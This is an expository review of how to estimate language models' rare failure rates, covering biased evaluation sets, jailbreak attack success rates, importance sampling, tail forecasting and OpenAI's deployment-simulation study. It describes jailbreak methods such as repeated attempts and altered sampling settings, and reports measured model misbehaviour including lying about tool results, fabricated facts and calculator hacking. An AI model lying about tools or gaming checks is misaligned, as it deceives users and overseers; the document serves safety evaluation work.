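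This matters for OpenAI's fixed jailbreak evaluations because the attackers who wrote the prompts were told to jailbreak past GPT models. OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol on these prompts are therefore expected. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prompts were also written to jailbreak earlier models, some of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

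Filtering for failures also increases the share of mislabeled questions. Suppose 2% of candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 90% of the others correctly. If a benchmark keeps only the questions the model appears to get wrong, about 17% of them will have wrong reference answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar share among 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with stronger models kept more examples on which human annotators disagreed.

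The effect could be worse for rare safety failures. If a model fails on 0.05% of inputs and the grader wrongly flags another 0.05%, half the recorded failures are acceptable responses. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) describes an audit that sorted apparent errors into real model errors, grader errors and defects in the benchmark. After experts regraded the answers, leading models scored close to the maximum on the main physics benchmarks. Developers could audit their recorded failures the same way before using them to test another model.

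### What the odds ratio can recover

A set that includes both failures and non-failures can still show which kinds of input are riskier, even when it cannot show how often the model fails. The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of non-failure. The odds ratio compares inputs that have a feature x with inputs that do not (x′):

OR = [P(fail | x) ÷ P(not fail | x)] ÷ [P(fail | x′) ÷ P(not fail | x′)].

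Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of long conversations and 0.02% of short ones. As in World A, the developer keeps every failure and 1% of non-failures. This multiplies the odds of failure by 100 for both groups, so the ratio of their odds stays the same.

| | Failure rate in traffic | Odds in traffic | Failure rate in set | Odds in set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long conversations | 0.2% | 0.0020 | 16.7% | 0.20 |
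| Short conversations | 0.02% | 0.00020 | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| Long ÷ short | 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 |

The developer therefore doesn't need to know what share of non-failures it kept to learn that the odds of failure are ten times as high in long conversations. When failures are rare, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the failure rates, so long conversations also fail about ten times as often.

Bareinboim and Pearl explain that selection does not change the odds ratio if selection is independent of the feature once the outcome is known, or independent of the outcome once the feature is known. Neither condition would hold if, for example, users reported failures in long conversations more often than failures in short ones. Both conditions would also normally be violated when a new model is tested on an old model's failures, because selection then depends on the old model's outcome.

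Sometimes an additional variable can correct the comparison. Bareinboim and Pearl discuss a study that overestimated the effect of oestrogen on endometrial cancer. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, and the suspected explanation was that women who noticed bleeding were more likely to see a doctor and so enter the data. Estimating the odds ratio separately for women with and without bleeding removes this bias. *A Simple Criterion for Controlling Selection Bias* (Chen and Pearl, 2013) gives a faster test of whether a causal graph permits such a correction.

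Turning the odds ratio into failure rates requires at least one absolute number. If the overall failure rate is known, Bareinboim and colleagues use Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of failure rates by language:

P(fail | x) = P(x | fail) × P(fail) ÷ [P(x | fail) × P(fail) + P(x | not fail) × P(not fail)].

For a new model, this is circular, because P(fail) is the deployment failure rate the developer wants to know. Suppose long conversations make up 10% of traffic and fail at a rate of 200 per 100,000, while short ones fail at 20 per 100,000, so the true overall rate is 38 per 100,000. Entering 38 for P(fail) gives the correct rates for long and short conversations, but entering 76 gives about 400 and 40. The evaluation set is compatible with both pairs of rates, and averaging either pair over traffic only returns the number the developer entered.

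Bareinboim and Pearl also show that a developer who knows how common the feature is in the population can recover the difference and the ratio between the failure rates. The developer can measure the share of long conversations in existing traffic without grading any responses, so the method doesn't require knowing the failure rate in advance. It works because the share in traffic must lie between the share among failures and the share among non-failures, and its position between them determines the overall failure rate.

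The method is impractical when failures are rare. In the example, long conversations make up 52.6% of failures, 9.984% of non-failures and 10% of traffic. The estimate depends on the difference between 9.984% and 10%. The developer would need about 3.4 million non-failures just to make the standard error as small as the failure rate. A slight change in the length of users' conversations would also make the estimate badly wrong.

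### Attack success rates

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. They often reword a request until the model fails and then record the prompt that worked, so they select prompts by outcome during the search. Results are usually summarized as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rate is normally the share of harmful goals that testers achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

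They give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the two rates estimate are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its intended quantity. To check these conditions, testers need to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they sample from, and what attackers can do.

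Attack success rates may not be comparable if they are based on different numbers of attempts. If an attack on one prompt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the 31% came from a single response.

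Huang and colleagues' jailbreak works by changing the settings that control how randomly a model chooses words. In a replication, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% under almost all settings. But more random settings increased the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts, because they gave more prompts a small chance of success. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study achieved 88% on the same model, although the two studies used different graders.

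The number of attempts per prompt can change which model looks safer. Suppose model A fails 2% of the time on every attack prompt, while model B always fails on 20% of the prompts and never on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, the attack success rates are 2% for A and 20% for B. With 392 attempts, they are almost 100% for A and still 20% for B. The deployment failure rate is an average over responses, so the single-attempt rate is the relevant one for estimating it. The rate over many attempts is more relevant to whether a determined attacker will eventually succeed.

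In tests of GPT-6 Astra with attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n attacks. For prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in content such as web pages, OpenAI instead reports that the model resisted an average of 99.79% of attacks. If attacks were independent and each succeeded 0.21% of the time, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) applies the stricter standard to easy tasks, which a model must solve on every run and in closely related versions.

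Attackers who tune a jailbreak on the same prompts they use to score it also inflate its measured success rate. The best of many templates will have scored well partly by luck, so its success rate should fall on new prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish results on the tuning prompts from results on unseen ones.

Even with the same number of attempts, the prompts or the grader can make a comparison invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from the study of 17 jailbreaks and found that answering only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They also give a hypothetical example in which two models each fail on half the prompts and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader misses more failures from one model and raises more false alarms on the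 other.

If the tested goals and methods match those of real attackers, a developer can estimate how much attacks add to the deployment failure rate by multiplying the single-attempt attack success rate by attacks' share of traffic. A record of successful red-team prompts is not enough for this calculation, because it omits the unsuccessful attempts and testers may have chosen methods that few users would try.

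### Why developers use failure-filtered sets

Failure-filtered sets are useful mainly because they contain more failures. In the running example, a developer who wanted 100 examples of the model failing on an attack would need about 500,000 random inputs from traffic but only 500 attack prompts. If a failure could cause serious harm, even one example may justify delaying a release or adding a safeguard. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly note that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof" that a failure is possible, even though it doesn't measure how common the failure is.

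These sets can also measure improvement after models have saturated easier tests, which is the reason OpenAI gives for them in its GPT-5 system card. A developer who fixes a known failure needs to check that it has not returned, most obviously by rerunning the inputs that caused it.

Developers can look for new failures efficiently by predicting which tests will be hard. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared ways of choosing 100 of the 500 software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified for testing AI agents. Random selection found a median of 27.4 failures, while selecting tasks that a language model had rated as difficult found a median of 53.0 and found more failures for all 13 agents. The difficult tasks are more useful to a developer looking for bugs to fix, but using their results to estimate the agents' failure rate on the whole benchmark would give a figure about twice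 as high as the actual rate.

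## Sampling with known probabilities to measure rare failures

A failure-filtered set contains many failures but does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely each input was to be included. A developer who sets those probabilities in advance and records them can favour inputs that are likely to cause failures and still get an unbiased estimate of the deployment failure rate. This method, called importance sampling, is a standard way to measure rare events in fields such as finance and manufacturing.

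### The estimator and why it is unbiased

As before, D(h) is the share of deployment traffic that input h makes up, and p(m, h) is the probability that model m fails on it. Let q(h) be the probability that the developer draws h for any one test. After n tests, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [D(hᵢ) ÷ q(hᵢ)] × Yᵢ,

where hᵢ is the input in test i, and Yᵢ is 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight.

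The proof that this is unbiased takes one line. A test draws h with probability q(h), and the model then fails with probability p(m, h), so the test's average contribution is

Σ q(h) × [D(h) ÷ q(h)] × p(m, h) = Σ D(h) × p(m, h) = R(m).

The sampling probability q(h) cancels, so the developer's preference for some inputs over others does not change the average of the estimate. But it can cancel only if it is above zero, so every input in traffic on which the model might fail must still have a positive probability of entering the test (overlap).

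A developer doesn't need to know D(h) if it draws test inputs from its own traffic logs. Suppose it has a million logged inputs and a classifier that flags likely attacks. It tests every flagged input and a random 1% of the rest, and counts each failure among the rest 100 times. An attack that the classifier misses still has a 1% chance of being tested, and counts 100 times if the model fails on it, so classifier misses make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. In the earlier example, classifier mistakes raised the estimate from 49 to 245 failures per 100,000 because the developer used the classifier to measure how common attacks were. Here it only needs to know the probability that each input was sampled.

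### When one failure dominates the estimate

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose a model always fails on two kinds of request, A and B, and never on anything else. Each kind makes up 10 of every 100,000 inputs, so the model fails on 20 of every 100,000. The developer knows about A but not B. It draws A in 10% of tests and B in only one of every 10 million, so each A input gets a weight of 0.001 and each B input gets a weight of 1,000.

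In a run of 1,000 tests, the model fails on about 100 A inputs, which together add 10 per 100,000 to the estimate. In 9,999 of 10,000 runs, no B input appears, and the estimate stays near 10 per 100,000, half the true rate. In the remaining run, a single B input adds 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1, so the estimated failure rate is slightly over 100%. The average over all runs is 20 per 100,000, which equals the true rate, as proved. In a typical run, however, the calculated standard error is only about 1 per 100,000, so the developer would have no sign that the estimate missed half the failures.

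A defensive mixture limits the weights. The developer draws a fraction λ of the tests at random from traffic and the rest from its preferred distribution, and calculates each weight from the combined probability. No weight can then exceed 1/λ. If λ is 10% in this example, the weight of a B input falls from 1,000 to about 9.9. A run now has a 1% chance of including a B input, which would raise the estimate to about 1,000 per 100,000. That is 50 times the true rate, but far closer to it than the 100% estimated without the mixture. The other 99% of runs still miss B, so the mixture limits how much an unexpected failure can distort the estimate but does little to help find it.

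### Random inputs and random outputs

The deployment failure rate depends on which inputs arrive and which responses the model samples, both of which vary by chance. Most methods for measuring rare failures estimate the effect of only one of these.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) started this line of research for language models. It varies the input and has the model always pick its most likely next token. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also varies the input. Three other papers fix the prompt and study the model's randomly sampled responses: *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language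 Model Output Distributions*, the source of the rewording experiment described earlier.

| Work | What varies | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs from artificial distributions | Share of inputs after which the model picks a given token |
| Kim and colleagues | Names and numbers in a maths problem | Share of versions that the model gets wrong by majority vote |
| *Estimating Tail Risks* | Responses to a fixed query | Probability of a harmful response to that query |
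| Reichherzer and colleagues | Responses to a fixed coding prompt | Probability of insecure code at that prompt |
| Liu and colleagues | Responses to a fixed prompt | Probability of a toxic or harmful response to that prompt |

### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of random English words, so they knew the exact probability of every input. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each of three small models to establish the true probabilities of their target tokens, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most targets even once.

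Their importance samplers calculated which changes to an input would make the target token more likely, and drew more inputs with those changes. An alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both approaches beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no input that produces the target.

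Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest targets. They also point out that Wu and Hilton's measure of accuracy is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The leading extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats parts of the model's internal values as independent when they may not be. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might still prefer an overestimate.

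A biased sample can save more tests when failures are more concentrated. In the running example, the 1,000-prompt evaluation set and 1,000 random inputs from traffic both give a standard error of about 70 per 100,000, so including so many attacks saves no tests. The best split would be 80.7% ordinary, 15.6% borderline and 3.7% attacks, which would need about a third as many tests as random sampling for the same precision. If the model never failed on ordinary inputs, and the developer knew this, the best split between the other two kinds would need about 73 times fewer tests than random sampling.

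Kim and colleagues found similarly uneven savings. They used nine school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. Their sampler starts by drawing all versions with equal probability, then repeatedly raises the probability of names and numbers that appear in failures. It ends with a defensive mixture in which 10% to 50% of the draws are uniform. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7, a pattern this sampler can exploit.

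The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, but most savings were less than fivefold. There was no saving on another problem, where the same model failed on 2.6% of versions. Majority voting helped because it removed many chance errors and left those that particular inputs consistently caused. A user who receives a single response would still see the chance errors, so the failure rate under voting is not the rate for that user.

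None of these studies uses deployment traffic in the numerator of the importance weight. Wu and Hilton use artificial text, and Kim and colleagues use a uniform distribution over names and numbers, so the proof of unbiasedness applies to the failure rate over those inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers and describe the resulting probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

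### Searching for rare outputs

Importance sampling also works on responses to a fixed prompt. The evaluator draws responses from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The evaluator knows both probabilities exactly, because a language model calculates the probability of each token it generates. The evaluator therefore needs access to the model's internals or at least to these probabilities.

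*Estimating Tail Risks* makes harmful answers more likely by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal values, a technique known as activation steering. It tested five models on 313 harmful queries. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and could measure a probability of around one in 10,000 with 500 responses. Testing only one response per query can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the queries, but for 74% of the queries, at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful.

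Reichherzer and colleagues studied failures that further training had made rare. In one task, a model had to compare two secret tokens without the time taken revealing anything about them. The original and trained versions typically produced no failures in 2,000 responses each, so direct testing at that scale could not show whether the training had helped. The researchers compared the probabilities that the two versions gave each next token, then reversed and amplified the change until failures were common. They labelled about 1,000 responses from this amplified model and used the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how fast the failure rate was changing. They then extended this trend back to the original and trained versions, assuming it was a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

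Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. These estimates assume a straight line, but the same responses also gave importance-sampling estimates that do not. The importance-sampling estimates worked well for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer functions, Reichherzer and colleagues found real cases of the problem with requests A and B. In one, the amplified model produced none of the failing programs found in the direct count. The estimate was 77 times too low, and the upper end of its 95% interval was a fiftieth of the direct count. In another, a single heavily weighted failure made the estimate 11 times too high, although that direct count contained only five failures. The straight-line estimates were close in both cases, but for versions of the model saved at other points in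 training, they were off by factors of about eight and five on the same two functions.

Liu and colleagues generate many responses at once from the unaltered model, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy responses in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, a response with a weight of 1% might become four copies with a weight of 0.25% each, which then continue differently. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, but a poor grouping makes it noisy. For a toxic continuation with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best grouping needed half as many samples as direct sampling, while grouping by toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many.

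With this method, a developer can reuse the samples after broadening the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, their better groupings gave estimates within about 2% of direct measurement. Reused samples from the steering method gave an estimate 58% too low, because steering had concentrated the samples on responses that met the old definition.

The largest efficiency gains so far are for simpler events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered model to produce the event while limiting how far it departs from the original. For events that depended on which tokens appeared, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. They also tested the approach of *Rare Event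 Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which makes a chain of small random changes to a response and favours those that raise a score. That approach found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000.

### Why precise output probabilities are not enough

Measuring p(m, h) precisely for a few chosen prompts gives little information about its average over traffic, as the rewording experiment showed. In one extreme case, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer a question harmfully was five in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the worst of 25 rewordings, about 300 million times higher.

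These methods could help if the prompts were a random sample of traffic. In the running example, knowing p(m, h) exactly for 1,000 random inputs would reduce the standard error from 70 to about 20 per 100,000. Most of the remaining error would come from the number of attacks in the sample, which would average only one.

But testing more inputs would usually be better. At 500 responses per input, measuring those 1,000 probabilities would take 500,000 responses. Collecting one response to each of 500,000 random inputs instead would give a standard error of about 3. Repeated sampling therefore makes most sense when representative inputs are scarce, or when a single prompt accounts for a lot of traffic, such as one that a company's software sends millions of times.

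### Forecasting the worst inputs at larger scale

A random sample may contain no failures but still include inputs on which the model comes close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near-failures to forecast what will happen with far more queries. They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score,

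ψ = −log(−log p),

and let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

This is the Gumbel-tail method, named after a standard distribution for maximums. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, then extend the line to rarer queries.

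For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. On the straight line through these two points, −log p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query's forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For most tests, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, because a model's probability of writing a given sentence is easy to calculate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all the query set sizes they tested,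 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

A deployment failure rate averages over all queries, so it differs from the probability for the worst query. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that the model would produce the behaviour at least once if it answered each query once. With 1,000 evaluation queries, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

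Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not test the method when the distributions differ. They suggest building the evaluation set from past usage or a small beta test, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The forecast accounts for deployment having more queries than the evaluation, but it does not correct for how a developer selected the test inputs.

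The method can also fail when the distributions match. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the evaluation set must contain the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment, which a random sample may miss. In the running example, 900 random inputs have a 41% chance of containing no attacks, while 90,000 would contain about 90. A line fitted only to ordinary and borderline inputs doesn't reflect how the model handles attacks. The forecast can also be too high or too low if the scores don't follow a straight line.

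Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The behaviour they forecast was an offensive first word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the result on another 2,050. They propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. This reduced the average squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks.

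*Estimating Tail Risks* reports that a related calculation accurately predicted the worst case, but in an easier test. The paper randomly split 7,725 queries, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 originals, into an evaluation set and a deployment set. Nearly every original would have had rewordings in both sets, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for new kinds of query.

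### What a clean result can show

Without a forecast or a biased sample, a developer who finds no failures can only set an upper limit on the rate. If a model fails on none of n random inputs from traffic, its deployment failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The exact limit is the R for which (1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05. For 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 49 per 100,000 takes about 6,100 inputs without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 per 100,000 takes about 300,000. The number of inputs also limits how rare a failure OpenAI can detect by replaying earlier traffic.

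Biased sampling can raise the guaranteed limit. If no input has a weight above W, the deployment failure rate can be up to W times the failure rate in the biased sample, so the limit rises to about 3W/n. In the running example's evaluation set, ordinary inputs have a weight of 4.9, so finding no failures in 1,000 prompts would guarantee only a rate below 1.5%. The developer would have tested so few ordinary inputs that the model could fail on many of them in deployment.

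Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The calculation compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other, and measures the evidence in bits. Each bit doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate. The table shows the results for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark.

| Higher failure rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Evidence for half that rate | Change in the odds |
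| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.78 bits | × 13.7 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.375 bits | × 1.30 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.038 bits | × 1.03 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.004 bits | × 1.003 |

A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but it hardly distinguishes one in 10,000 from one in 20,000, because the model would probably pass at either rate. When one rate is twice the other, shifting the odds tenfold toward the lower rate takes 458 prompts without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, but about 46,000 if it is 0.01%. With 520 prompts, seeing no failures is stronger evidence about which rate is right than seeing exactly one if the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence if it is below that.

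These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes within each template, Kaur's formula implies that 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

A targeted search can provide more evidence than a fixed set of prompts if the developer knows how often it would succeed. Suppose a red-teaming campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts when the higher rate is 0.1%. If the campaign also finds harm in 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful one provides only about 0.6 bits. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses, because each prompt depends on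 earlier responses. Developers can estimate the 90% figure by running the campaign on models known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the result.

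## Replaying earlier deployment traffic through a new model

A developer with a deployed product can avoid most of these selection problems by drawing test inputs at random from its own traffic. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI. They took conversations between users and one model, had the next model write the replies, and compared its failure rates with those they measured after its release. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether a developer can estimate a deployment failure rate in advance.

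### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from the old model's traffic and keep each conversation up to and including that message. They call this the prefix. The new model writes the next response, and a grader (here GPT-5 Thinking) checks it for each kind of failure. After release, the same grader, with the same instructions, checks a random sample of the new model's real responses.

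The simulation estimates Σ D_old(h) × p(m, h), the new model's failure rate on the old model's inputs. In Theorem 2's terms, the separating feature is the whole prefix. Overlap holds because the prefixes come from traffic, and every importance weight is 1. The estimate can be wrong if inputs change after release, the test setup differs from the real product, the sample leaves out some traffic, or the grader makes mistakes.

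The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine other kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. This gave 60 forecasts, 20 for each model after GPT-5. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

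### Forecasting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, the failure-filtered sets that OpenAI also calls Production Benchmarks. They made 27 comparisons, covering nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 of these, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Across all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

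The simulation's lead on the larger changes comes from five cases, two about help with violent crime and three about extremism. Every model had a perfect score on Challenging Prompts for extremism, so the scores predicted no change and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. That is a real weakness of a fixed test set, but the simulation also had little evidence on extremism. Its rates ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000, or at most about four in 200,000 responses.

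Before release, a developer also has only the simulation's forecasts and can't know which rates will actually change by a factor of 1.5 or more. According to the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least that size in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in ten of them. In the 15 comparisons where it forecast a smaller change, it got the direction right in ten.

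### Forecasting the rate itself

The correlation between predicted and observed rates across all 60 forecasts was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 per 100,000 if too high or 6.7 if too low.

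These figures are less impressive than they seem, because some kinds of failure are always much more common than others. A developer could get similar figures by assuming that the new model will fail at the same rates as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's observed rates, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

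Williams and colleagues tested this comparison formally. If a forecast gives a rate r, and the grader then finds K failures in N responses, the forecast's score is

−[K log r + (N − K) log(1 − r)] ÷ N.

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate on 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation is better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

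The table shows three of the simulation's better forecasts for GPT-5.4, followed by three of its worse ones.

| Failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
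| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The forecast was 1.7, compared with 11.0 for GPT-5.2, so a developer would have expected the problem to shrink by 85%, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The forecasts were also too low for 12 of the 20 categories, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model.

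The average score depends heavily on a few common failures, because the same relative error affects the score more when there are more cases. Leaving out fabricated facts would turn the overall result in the simulation's favour, while leaving out lying about tools would make the result much worse for the simulation.

The simulation did better than the previous rate on eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute the overall result partly to the many rates that barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. However, grouping categories by how much they changed selects on the outcome. In the first group, the previous rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, so it was easier to beat there.

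The Decoder's news report on the study, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, includes the 92% and 54% figures but omits the overall result and the calculator hacking error.

### Turning Challenging Prompts scores into rates

Challenging Prompts scores are far higher than deployment rates, so Williams and colleagues had to convert them. For each category, they fitted the line

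log(observed rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

to the results of three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation beat these predictions on six of nine categories (p = 0.047).

GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses to the Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, making this one of the line's biggest errors. The simulation had forecast 12.0. Failure-filtered sets can mislead in this way because a new model may stop failing on the selected conversations but still fail on others in ordinary traffic, as GPT-5.4 did.

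### Changes to the forecasts

The researchers registered their hypotheses and forecasts publicly before GPT-5.4's release, but changed the forecasts afterwards. The table shows the statistical test results at each stage. A low p-value favours the simulation.

| Version of the forecasts | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
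| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April version came from a more realistic simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so they could not have tuned the forecasts to match the outcomes. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which did not clearly beat either alternative.

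The final version corrects an error in the calculation for Challenging Prompts and a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The copying error had made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Both corrections weakened the case for the simulation, so there is little reason to suspect the team of adjusting the analysis to favour it. Williams and colleagues say the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory.

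### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because inputs changed or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic, after its release. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for GPT-5.4's failure rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate on prefixes from its own traffic, and r(5.4) for its observed rate. Then

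r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error. The first bracket is the error from using old inputs, since the model and the test setup are the same in both simulations. The second is the error from the test setup, since the inputs now come from the right traffic.

The test setup caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they ran the model with different software from the real product, a problem they say they have since fixed. With a perfect test setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The setup error and the remaining error can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that both were small.

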